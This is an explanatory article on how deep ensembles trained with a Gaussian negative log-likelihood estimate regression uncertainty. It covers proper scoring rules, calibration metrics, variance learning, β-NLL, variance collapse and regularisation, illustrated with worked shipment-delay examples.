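# Deep ensembles trained with a Gaussian negative log-likelihood: how they estimate predictive uncertainty and how they compare with other methods

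## What makes an uncertainty estimate good?

A deep ensemble is a small group of neural networks that together predict a number and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. Each network starts from its own random weights and learns to output two values for every input: a mean, which is its best guess, and a variance, which is its estimate of how widely the true value may scatter around that guess. Combining the outputs gives one probability distribution, from which a user can read a range such as "between 7 and 13, with 90% probability". Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate deep ensembles as the gold standard in their survey of uncertainty methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, but it focuses on classification (predicting a category) and covers regression (predicting a number) only in part.

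An ordinary regression network outputs a single number. Suppose it predicts that a shipment will arrive in 10 days, and the factory has enough parts for 12 days. If shipments usually arrive within a day of the prediction, the factory can wait. If they are often three days off, the factory should probably order a backup. The prediction is 10 days in both cases, so the factory can't decide from the prediction alone.

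*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of this choice, known as selective prediction. A user can act on the predicted mean and incur a loss equal to the squared error, or abstain (for example, by passing the case to a human expert) and incur a fixed loss λ. If the predicted variance is correct, it equals the expected squared error. The best rule is therefore to act when the variance is at most λ and abstain otherwise, but errors in the variance can lead the user to the wrong choice.

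### Coverage, width and calibration

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every range of values the target might take. For the networks discussed here, it is usually a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the target with a stated probability. The central 90% interval leaves 5% of the probability on each side. For a Gaussian, this interval is μ ± 1.645σ.

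Coverage is the share of test targets that fall inside their intervals. If a model's 90% intervals contain only 70% of the targets, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident; if they contain 99%, it is underconfident. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies at every level, not just at 90%. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictions are, usually measured by the average interval width. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe the goal of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

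Checking coverage is not enough, because useless intervals can have the right coverage. If a forecaster gave an interval from minus infinity to infinity nine times out of ten, and a range that cannot contain the outcome the tenth time, the coverage would be exactly 90%.

Intervals can have nearly correct coverage even when the forecaster ignores useful information. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 whose mean changed at random from one outcome to the next. The ideal forecaster knew the current mean. The "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time, like someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather from the yearly average. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes, and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%. But the climatological intervals were 4.65 wide on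 average, compared with 3.29 for the ideal ones, and they carried no information about which outcomes would be high or low.

Comparing average width as well as coverage helps, but it can still favor worse intervals. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated a time series in which some steps are much noisier than others, and compared several ways of building 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts. Intervals taken from the true distribution at each step covered 95.01% of outcomes with an average width of 4.00. Another method, tuned for the smallest possible average width, covered 94.98% with an average width of only 3.79. It did this by shrinking the interval to a single point whenever the next value was hardest to predict and making up the lost coverage on easier steps.

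The same thing can happen by accident. A model with 90% coverage on a test set may have 99% coverage on most inputs and 60% on the rest, which may be the inputs that matter.

### Noise and ignorance

An interval can be wide for two reasons. Identical shipments on the same route take different times, and no amount of past data will remove that scatter, which is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. The network may also have seen only four shipments on the route, in which case even its estimate of the average time will be poor. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data of the same kind should reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

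The border between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. If the factory starts recording whether each shipment needs a customs inspection, a network can learn to predict some of the scatter in arrival times. More generally, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce noise that looked irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Some randomness may remain even with more information. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates noise that is irreducible only relative to a chosen model from randomness built into the underlying physical theory, but notes that both behave alike in the usual calculations. For practical purposes, Gillis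 and Trappenberg seem right to call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) raise a sharper objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities each and then confuse them. "Aleatoric", for example, can mean the scatter in the data, the uncertainty that would remain after infinite training data, or a trained model's current estimate of that remaining uncertainty, which can be badly off when data is limited.

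Deep ensembles produce two numbers that people tend to read as the two kinds of uncertainty. The noise variance is the variance that a network predicts for the target, and disagreement is the variance of the networks' predicted means. Both come from trained networks, and either can be a poor estimate of the uncertainty it is supposed to measure.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to start from the decision, and define uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the best available action. For squared error, this is the variance. For the logarithmic loss described next, it is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The appropriate measure of uncertainty therefore depends on the loss that a mistake causes.

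### Proper scores

A score assigns a single number to a predictive distribution F and the observed target y, with lower values better here. A score is proper if, whatever distribution G the targets come from, predicting G gives the lowest expected score. It is strictly proper if only G achieves that minimum. Proper scores account for both calibration and sharpness, so neither the climatological forecaster nor one who gives up on hard cases can beat, on average, a better-informed forecaster who honestly reports what they believe.

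The most common one for deep ensembles is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or Gaussian NLL:

NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

This is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast placed on the observed value, which statisticians often call the logarithmic score. The first term grows with σ, so it penalizes vague forecasts. The second divides the squared error by the variance, so it penalizes an error more when the forecast was confident. The same formula is the training loss for the networks in a deep ensemble, though the constant ½ log 2π is often omitted because it doesn't affect training.

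The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares whole curves. Write F(t) for the forecast probability that the target is at most t. A perfect forecast would jump from 0 to 1 exactly at y, and the CRPS adds up the squared gap between F and that step:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt

where 1{t ≥ y} equals 1 when t is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a Gaussian, with z = (y − μ)/σ, the integral becomes

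CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. The result is in the units of the target, and for a forecast that names a single value it is just the absolute error.

When a forecast consists only of an interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α, the interval score applies:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

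The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty for each unit by which the target falls outside it, so lower is better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 per unit. On the time series with changing noise, Gneiting and Raftery found that the method with narrow intervals, which had looked better on coverage and width, had an average score of 10.64, worse than the 9.55 for intervals from the true distribution.

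### One late shipment

In the shipment example, two models both predict a mean of 10 days, one with a standard deviation of 2 days and the other with a standard deviation of half a day. The shipment arrives on day 13.

| | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | 6.71 to 13.29 | 9.18 to 10.82 |
| Covers the target? | Yes | No |
| NLL | 2.74 | 18.23 |
| CRPS | 1.99 | 2.72 |
| Interval score (90%) | 6.58 | 45.20 |

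Both models made the same error of 3 days. The cautious model's NLL of 2.74 is the sum of 1.61 for its width and 1.13 for the error. The confident model's NLL includes only 0.23 for width but 18 for the error, because 3 days is six of its standard deviations. Its CRPS rises far less. If a third model had predicted a standard deviation of 0.1, its NLL would be about 449 and its CRPS 2.94. As the predicted standard deviation shrinks toward zero and the error stays the same, the CRPS approaches the absolute error, while the NLL grows without limit.

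A few overconfident predictions can therefore dominate an average. Suppose two models predict the same means for many shipments, but one always predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 days and the other always predicts 2. Most arrivals scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, as the confident model predicts, and the rest are three-day misses like the one above. The confident model has the worse average NLL once the misses exceed about 6 in 100, but it keeps the better average CRPS until they reach about 24 in 100. Both rankings are valid, and they differ because NLL penalizes these misses more heavily.

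The effect also appears in real forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model (an ensemble of physical simulations, not neural networks). The runs agreed too closely: the typical error was 3.30 millibars and the typical spread only 2.13, a ratio of 1.55. They then multiplied every spread by a common factor and looked for the one that gave the best score. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS, close to that ratio, but 2.41 under the logarithmic score. In a number of cases the five runs had nearly coincided, and the logarithmic score penalised those cases so heavily that widening all the forecasts to reduce the penalties improved the overall score.

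They also tried using the density at the observed value, without the logarithm, as a score. This score is not proper, although it looks reasonable. It gave the best result at a factor of 0.05, which would make an already overconfident system nearly certain of its predictions.

Is the harshness of the NLL a fault? The analysis by Schneider and colleagues gives one way to think about it. Take the choice between acting and abstaining, and average the user's loss over many possible abstention costs λ, giving each cost above some small ε the weight ε/λ². Costs below σ² lead the user to abstain and pay λ; costs above it lead the user to act and pay the squared error. The average is

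∫ from ε to σ² of λ · (ε/λ²) dλ + ∫ from σ² to ∞ of (y − μ)² · (ε/λ²) dλ = ε [ log(σ²/ε) + (y − μ)²/σ² ]

which is the Gaussian NLL again, apart from a constant and a change of scale. Ranking models by NLL therefore amounts to assuming this particular spread of costs. Half the weight lies between ε and 2ε, where abstaining is so cheap that only predictions with a tiny stated variance go ahead. A user in that position should indeed fear a confident miss above all. Most users are not in that position, and Schneider and colleagues call the implied belief pathological. They propose scores that state the assumed costs openly.

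The CRPS has the opposite weakness. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that it can be quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) lists as an advantage that the CRPS stays finite even when a forecast gave the outcome zero probability, since one misguided forecast then affects the average less. For the factory that ran out of parts on day 12, the gap between 1.99 and 2.72 probably understates the difference between the two models.

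Propriety alone does not determine which forecast is better, because it guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Real forecasts are all imperfect, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the score.

The NLL can be negative, and its value depends on the target's units. Switching a target from metres to millimetres adds log 1000, or about 6.9, to every prediction's NLL, even though the predictions are no better or worse. An NLL is therefore useful only for comparison with another NLL on the same data in the same units.

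### When the metrics disagree

Many studies report a calibration metric alongside the proper scores. One common type, a calibration error, takes a series of probability levels and averages the gap between each level and the share of targets observed there. Another is the expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE. It sorts predictions into bins by their stated standard deviation and compares, within each bin, the typical stated uncertainty with the typical actual error:

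ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

Here RMSE is the root mean squared error, and RMV is the square root of the mean predicted variance. An ENCE of zero means that the predicted and actual errors match in every bin.

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) tested how far such metrics agree by comparing 13 of them on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. The models were ensembles of five small networks trained with the Gaussian NLL, but unlike in a standard deep ensemble, each network was trained on its own random resample of the training data. The paper also uses "calibration" more broadly than usual, to include the accuracy of the predicted mean.

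The NLL, CRPS and interval score ranked the real datasets in much the same order as plain RMSE did, while the calibration errors and the ENCE ranked them in a partly reversed order. On one dataset, the ensemble appeared highly reliable by the proper scores but had its worst results on the calibration metrics. Some of this disagreement is expected, because a target that is hard to predict will have a high CRPS even if the intervals are well calibrated, whereas a calibration error doesn't account for difficulty.

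Wibbeke and colleagues' more worrying result concerned recalibration, which adjusts a model's uncertainties after training. They applied four established recalibration methods. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse, so a researcher could usually show an improvement by choosing a favourable metric.

To test which metrics were reliable, the study then deliberately degraded simulated predictions whose true uncertainty was known. When it cut every standard deviation by 10%, the calibration metrics almost always detected the change, while the proper scores generally moved by less than the 3% the study required. This counts less against proper scores than it may seem, because they are nearly flat around their best value. For a perfect Gaussian forecast, a 10% cut lowers the coverage of 90% intervals to about 86% but raises the expected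 NLL by only 0.012. Percentage change in NLL is also an unreliable measure, because the zero point depends on the units. When the study degraded the means too, the NLL was the only proper score to detect it reliably.

Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE for general use, with at least 500 to 1,000 test examples, since smaller sets gave unstable results. The ENCE is a useful check on whether stated errors match real ones, but like coverage, it can give a good score to an uninformative forecast. The climatological forecaster, who issued the same distribution for every case, stated a standard deviation of √2 and had a typical error of √2, so its ENCE would be close to zero.

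## How does the Gaussian loss teach a network its own error?

Shipping records contain arrival times but not the uncertainty of each arrival. A network can still learn to predict a variance, because the Gaussian NLL compares that variance with the network's errors.

### From one input to two outputs

Each network in a deep ensemble is a mean-variance network. An input x, such as a shipment's route, weight and season, passes through several layers that turn it into a list of internal features. Two output units then use the same features. One computes the mean μ(x), which can be any number. The other computes a raw value a(x), which can be negative, so a further step has to turn it into a valid variance. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, the paper that proposed the method, used

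σ²(x) = log(1 + exp(a(x))) + 10⁻⁶

The first term is the softplus function, which is close to a when a is large and close to zero, but still positive, when a is very negative. The small constant is a floor that prevents numerical trouble when the loss divides by the variance. For each training example, the loss is the Gaussian NLL without its constant,

L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

and training adjusts the weights to lower its average. If the variance were the same fixed number for every input, only the squared error would matter, and this would be ordinary regression.

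The design goes back to Nix and Weigend's *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994). They used an exponential instead of the softplus and gave the variance its own hidden layer, fed by both the raw input and the features behind the mean. In their experience, a variance unit attached directly to the mean's features did worse. In an example from *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), one input variable determines the mean and another determines the scatter, so a network trained only to predict the mean may discard the second variable. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes note in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) that most modern networks nevertheless just add a second output unit.

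### The two gradients

Differentiating the loss with respect to each output gives

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

Training moves the predicted mean toward the target, but more weakly where the predicted variance is large. Nix and Weigend described this as weighted regression, since the network concentrates on examples it can predict well. The same weighting can stall training when the predicted variance is wrong. Training raises the predicted variance when the squared error exceeds it and lowers it when the squared error is smaller, so the variance's target is in effect the squared error.

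A single squared error is a very noisy target for the predicted variance σ², but averaging many of them reduces the noise. Suppose there is unlimited data at a single input x, and the predicted mean is fixed at some value μ, right or wrong. The expected loss is then ½ log σ² + R/(2σ²), where R = E[(y − μ)²] is the expected squared residual. Its derivative with respect to σ² is (σ² − R)/(2σ⁴), which is negative when σ² is below R and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest when σ² equals R.

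Now let f be the true average of the target at x and τ² the true variance around it. Writing y − μ as (y − f) + (f − μ) and squaring gives

R = E[(y − f)²] + 2(f − μ) E[y − f] + (f − μ)² = τ² + (f − μ)²

The middle term vanishes because y − f averages to zero. The best predicted variance is therefore the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) derive this result in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* for a single variance shared by all inputs and extend it to variances that depend on the input.

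Substituting σ² = R gives an expected loss of ½ log R + ½. If the mean can also vary, this loss is lowest when μ = f, so in principle minimizing it gives the true mean and the true variance.

### A quiet route and a noisy route

Suppose shipments on two routes both take 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of half a day on the quiet route and 2 days on the noisy one. The network can adjust its outputs for each route separately, and starts by predicting a mean of 8 days and a variance of 1 for both.

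| | Quiet route | Noisy route |
|---|---|---|
| True noise variance | 0.25 | 4 |
| Expected squared residual at the start | 4.25 | 8 |
| Gradient for the mean at the start | −2 | −2 |
| Gradient for the variance at the start | −1.625 | −3.5 |
| Final mean | 10 | 10 |
| Final variance | 0.25 | 4 |
| Final 90% interval | 9.18 to 10.82 | 6.71 to 13.29 |

All four gradients are negative, so gradient descent raises all four outputs at first. On the quiet route, this moves the variance away from the correct value of 0.25, because the mean is still 2 days off and the loss counts that error as scatter. If both outputs are updated in small steps at the same rate, the quiet variance climbs to about 1.34. By then the mean has reached about 9 and the average squared residual has shrunk to match the variance, which then starts falling toward 0.25. On the noisy route, the variance simply climbs to 4.

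### The predicted variance includes misfit

A network that is too simple or too strongly regularised may keep predicting a mean of 8 for the quiet route. Its variance there then settles at 4.25, about the same as on the noisy route, so a user can't tell from the variance alone whether a route is unpredictable or badly modelled.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows the problem in a deep ensemble. The simulated target swings rapidly with almost no noise at small inputs, and changes slowly with a lot of noise at large ones. At small inputs, the ensemble missed the swings and predicted far too much noise. Across all inputs, the average distance between the predicted and true noise levels fell from 0.235 with 100 training examples to 0.122 with 500, but the ensemble still overestimated the noise at small inputs.

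In an extreme case, *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) assumes noise-free data, so its predicted variance consists entirely of misfit, though the paper still labels it aleatoric. Nix and Weigend deliberately used the same effect when predicting the intensity of a laser whose measurement noise was small and known. They took the predicted variance to show where their model fitted poorly.

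Including misfit in the variance is mostly an advantage for a prediction interval, because the user wants to know how far the target may fall from the prediction, whatever the reason. On the quiet route with the predicted mean stuck at 8 days, the 90% interval would run from about 4.6 to 11.4 days and contain 99.7% of arrivals. This interval is wider than necessary, but safer than one based on the true noise alone, which would miss nearly all of them. Including misfit is harmful when someone reads the variance as irreducible noise and concludes that more data or a better model wouldn't help.

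### Fitting the variance on held-out data

The calculation above assumed unlimited data. With limited data, a flexible network can fit its training targets too closely, and the variance then learns from residuals that are smaller than those on new data. Nix and Weigend anticipated this in 1994 and trained in three phases:

1. Split the data into halves A and B. Train only the mean on A, using the squared error, and stop when the error on B reaches its minimum.
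2. Freeze the mean. Train the variance on B to predict the squared errors there, using A to decide when to stop.
3. Split the data again, unfreeze everything, and train both outputs together on the full loss, stopping at the minimum on the new held-out half.

They tested the procedure on simulated data with known noise, using 1,000 examples for training and 100,000 for evaluation. The average NLL on the evaluation data was 0.882 after the first phase, 0.566 after the second and 0.462 after the third. The true mean and variance would have given 0.441. About 67.0% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% expected of a Gaussian.

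The method did less well on the laser data, where only 88.0% of errors on the evaluation points fell within two standard deviations, compared with 94.9% on the training data. Nix and Weigend knew that these errors weren't Gaussian, but overfitting probably explains much of the gap between the two figures. The third phase fits the mean and variance to the same examples again, with only early stopping to keep the variance from overfitting.

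Standard deep ensembles train the mean and variance outputs together from the start instead of in phases. Jordahn and colleagues recently returned to the second phase, fitting the variance on held-out data after training the mean.

### The cost of assuming a Gaussian

The best variance equals R even when the targets aren't Gaussian, because the loss is lowest at the true mean and variance whatever the shape of the scatter. But an interval also depends on that shape, so it can be wrong even when the mean and variance are right.

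Skewed targets show this clearly. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 day, so that short delays are common and long ones rare. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean and standard deviation of 1 day, and its 90% interval runs from −0.64 to 2.64 days. This interval contains 92.9% of delays, close to the intended 90%, but it includes impossible negative delays, and every delay outside it is longer than 2.64 days. A simple remedy is to transform the target before training. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Total Kinetic Energy Distributions in Neutron-Induced Fission* (2026), for example, models log(1 + Y) instead of the target Y and then converts the intervals back.

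Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values more often than a Gaussian does. The standard alternative to the Gaussian is Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails when its "degrees of freedom" ν is small and is nearly Gaussian when ν is large. If the targets follow a t-distribution with ν = 5, the best-fitting Gaussian's 90% intervals cover 91.3% of them, slightly too many, while its 99% intervals cover only 97.9%, missing 2.1% of targets instead of 1%.

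Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, adds a third output for ν, next to the mean μ and a scale s. The loss becomes

L = log s + ((ν + 1)/2) log(1 + (y − μ)²/(νs²)) + c(ν)

where c(ν) doesn't depend on the error. The squared error is now inside a logarithm, which limits the influence of outliers. The pull on the mean is (ν + 1)(y − μ)/(νs² + (y − μ)²). With s = 1 and ν = 5, an error of 1 pulls with strength 1, an error of 3 with 1.29, and an error of 10 with only 0.57. Under the Gaussian loss with σ = 1, the pulls would be 1, 3 and 10. Outliers also inflate the scale much less. In Pourkamali-Anaraki's experiments, the t-distributed networks gave narrower intervals than Gaussian ones while keeping proper coverage. One drawback for ensembles is that the design allows any ν above 1, and the variance is infinite when ν is 2 or less, so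 pooling by variances would fail.

The evidence is mixed on whether Student's t should be the default. *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions* (Hsia, Heyen and colleagues, 2026) found that it generally did best regardless of the noise in the data, but tested it in Bayesian networks, where the spread came from randomly sampled weights instead of a variance output. *Mask2Cause* (2026) is closer to the case here because it kept separate outputs for the mean and spread and changed only the loss. Its task was to work out which variables influence which, scored by F1 (1 is perfect). On heavy-tailed data, Student's t scored 0.815 and the Gaussian 0.495. On Gaussian data, Student's t scored 0.539 and the Gaussian 0.970. F1 doesn't measure interval quality here, but these results are reason enough to check the residuals for heavy tails before switching to Student's t.

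A Gaussian fits two-peaked targets poorly. Suppose half of the shipments catch a ferry and take about 5 days, while the others miss it and take about 15, each with a standard deviation of half a day. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 10 days, when almost nothing arrives, and a 90% interval from 1.7 to 18.3 days. Pooling several such networks doesn't help, because minimizing the loss moves them all toward the same mean. Bishop's *Mixture Density Networks* (1994) addressed this problem, noting that the average of several correct answers is not necessarily correct.

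Bishop's solution was to have the network output several Gaussians, each with its own weight π, mean and variance. As *Bayesian Neural Networks vs. Mixture Density Networks* (2025) sets out, training then maximises the likelihood of the whole mixture, which means minimising

L = −log Σₖ πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²)

Here N is the Gaussian density, and the weights are positive and sum to 1. Each target mainly affects the components that already give it a high density, so one component can settle at 5 days and another at 15. On the ferry example, the best mixture has an expected NLL of about 1.42, compared with 3.03 for the best single Gaussian.

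Mixtures are harder to train, though. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) calls them notoriously unstable, and *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) warns that they can get stuck in poor local minima or collapse into a single Gaussian. That paper's own training method converges up to ten times faster. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found the plain Gaussian satisfactory in their experiments, but suggested using mixtures or heavy-tailed distributions where it is too restrictive.

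### Inputs without data

None of these losses constrains the outputs at inputs where there are no data. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, write the Gaussian loss as an average over the data distribution, in which an input that never occurs has no weight.

Suppose the company opens an air route that does not appear in its records. Two networks could have exactly the same loss on the old routes while one predicts a standard deviation of half a day for air freight and the other predicts 5 days, so training gives no reason to prefer either. The predicted variance for air freight comes from weights fitted to other routes, and may be far too small. Requiring the outputs to change smoothly from one input to the next doesn't solve the problem. Jordahn and colleagues point out that a smooth classifier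 has to pass through uncertain predictions on the way from one class to another, but a mean-variance network can move smoothly between two means while its predicted variance stays small.

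## What goes wrong when mean and variance are trained together?

Training the mean and the variance on the same examples can fail in two ways. The mean can stay badly wrong for inputs where the network could have learned it, because the loss gives those inputs too little weight. The variance can also collapse towards zero, because the network fits its training targets almost exactly and leaves almost no error for the variance to match. A remedy for one failure often does not help with the other.

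### Badly fitted points lose influence

Seitzer and colleagues showed the first failure on a curve that should be easy to learn, y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus a little Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01). Networks trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, but networks trained with the Gaussian NLL still missed part of the curve after 10 million. Larger networks and higher learning rates helped somewhat, but most settings never gave a good fit.

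The problem comes from the gradient for the mean, (μ − y)/σ². Early in training, the network's features are too crude to follow the wave, so it learns roughly the best straight line and raises the variance to match the remaining errors. This state is quite stable because the errors above and below the line cancel. Eventually the network starts to fit one stretch of the wave (the left end, in this experiment), and the variance it predicts there shrinks. The errors in that stretch then dominate the updates because the gradient divides them by a very small number.

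The average squared residual is about 0.08 where the network predicts a flat line through a full wave, and 0.0001, the noise variance, where it follows the curve perfectly. If the predicted variances match these values, an error of a given size produces a gradient for the predicted mean that is 800 times larger in the well-fitted region than in the badly fitted one. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in how often each point is effectively sampled. In their experiment, the effective probability of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

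The same thing can happen with shipments. On the quiet route, a mean stuck 2 days too low gave a variance of 4.25 instead of 0.25, so errors there would get one-seventeenth the weight of errors on a well-fitted route with the same noise. If the network could adjust each route separately, the mean would still reach the correct value, only more slowly. But a real network shares parameters across many routes, and updates that refine the well-fitted route can outweigh those that would correct the other.

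Giving some points less weight is sensible when the scatter is real, since one late arrival on a noisy route is weak evidence about that route's average. It does harm when the network predicts high variance because its mean fits the data poorly. Seitzer and colleagues found an example in a simulated task of predicting how an object moves after an agent acts on it. The network trained on the Gaussian NLL predicted high variance for the most important points, where the agent and the object interacted, and practically ignored them.

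### β-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

L_β = [σ^(2β)] × (½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²))

The square brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the factor would contribute a gradient of its own and move the minimum. The gradients become

∂L_β/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ^(2−2β)

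∂L_β/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ^(4−2β))

These are the original gradients times a positive number. For a single input with unlimited data, they still vanish on average at the true mean and variance. What changes is how strongly each point pulls on the mean:

| β | Weight on an error | At σ = 0.1 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Gaussian NLL) | 1/σ² | 100 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/σ | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

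At β = 1, the mean output receives exactly the gradient of the squared error, and the variance output still learns. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5. Both 0.5 and 1 gave good fits on the sine curve. The extra factor makes the value of L_β useless as a score, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the ordinary NLL and, optionally, the RMSE.

They also compared losses on 12 small tabular datasets from the UCI repository, a standard benchmark for regression. The table shows on how many datasets each loss had the best test NLL or one statistically indistinguishable from it, and gives the scores on the Energy dataset.

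| Loss | Best or tied on NLL (of 12) | Energy: NLL | Energy: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian NLL | 3 | 3.22 | 2.25 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 5 | 2.41 | 1.12 |
| Student's t | 10 | 2.46 | 2.26 |
| VBEM* (a prior on the variance) | 8 | 1.91 | 1.08 |
| Squared error | – | – | 0.92 |

β-NLL improved the mean on most datasets, but it did not fully repair it. Squared error was best or tied for best on RMSE on all 12 datasets, against 7 for β-NLL with β = 0.5 and 5 for the plain loss. And on likelihood, Student's t and VBEM* did better than β-NLL. Both allow for uncertainty about the variance itself, which Seitzer and colleagues think softens the penalty when the variance is wrong. Student's t was no better than the plain loss on RMSE, so it seems to have improved the NLL mainly by having heavier tails. Methods with a prior on the variance are harder to implement and slower to train, because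 they need random samples to evaluate the prior.

Results in the other experiments were also mixed. On the moving-object task, β = 0.5 cut the RMSE from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly below the 0.0068 for squared error. On depth estimation from photographs, the RMSE improved only from 0.385 to 0.379, and the NLL got worse, from 4.52 to 7.50. β-NLL is therefore worth trying when the mean is poor, but it doesn't reliably give better predictive distributions.

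### When the variance collapses

If a network predicts a training target exactly, so that μ = y, the squared error is zero and the loss for that example is just ½ log σ², which has no lower bound. The loss is −2.3 at σ = 0.1 and −4.6 at σ = 0.01, and every further division of σ by ten subtracts another 2.3. The gradient with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²), which is always positive, so training keeps lowering the variance, and the gradient grows as the variance shrinks.

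If the network fits one training example exactly and can keep lowering the variance there without spoiling its predictions elsewhere, the average training loss can fall towards minus infinity. In practice, something has to stop the fall, such as the end of training or a floor on the variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a floor of 10⁻⁶, which lets the standard deviation σ fall to about 0.001. At that σ, an error of 0.1 on a new example would add 5,000 to its NLL.

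The variance becomes too small well before the fit is exact. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, gives the general rule. At the same inputs, the expected squared error on new targets exceeds the expected squared error on the training targets by

2 Cov(y, μ)

where the covariance measures how closely the prediction follows the particular target it was trained on. Take the noisy route, with its true variance of 4, and suppose the company has records of four shipments and the network predicts their average. The covariance is 4/4 = 1. The squared residuals average 3 on the four recorded shipments but 5 on new ones, so a variance that matches the training residuals is already much too small. With only one recorded shipment, the network predicts it exactly. The training residual is zero, while the squared error on new shipments averages 8. Variance collapse is the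 extreme case of this ordinary optimism.

Jordahn and colleagues trained networks on 110,000 molecules from QM9, a standard chemistry dataset, to predict properties such as U0, the internal energy at absolute zero. For U0, the plain Gaussian loss gave a test NLL of 28.5. Multiplying every predicted variance by one constant, chosen on held-out molecules, lowered it to −2.93, so the high NLL came mostly from the overall scale of the variances. On many of the properties, the networks still ranked molecules correctly from most to least certain, even though the variances were far too small.

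Collapse does not always happen. The same rescaling changed the NLL only from 0.679 to 0.546 on California Housing and from 3.43 to 3.38 on Year, both tabular datasets. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that training on both stopped before the networks could fit their targets exactly.

### Penalising both outputs

A common defence against overfitting is regularisation, which here means adding a penalty on large weights. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied how strong the penalty should be and where to put it. They used one network for the mean, with weights θ, and a separate one for the precision (1/σ²), with weights φ, and minimised

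ρ × NLL + (1 − ρ) × [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²]

Here ρ sets the importance of fitting the data relative to keeping the weights small, and γ divides the penalty between the two networks. Both lie between 0 and 1. Training networks across a grid of values on simulated and real data gave much the same map each time:

- With ρ near 0, both outputs are flat and ignore the data.
- With a heavy penalty on the mean, the mean is flat and the variance treats the whole pattern as noise.
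- With a weak penalty on the mean, the mean passes through the training targets and the variance collapses.
- With a moderate penalty on the mean and almost none on the precision, the predicted standard deviation copies each training residual.
- In a region between these extremes, both outputs follow the data without overfitting.

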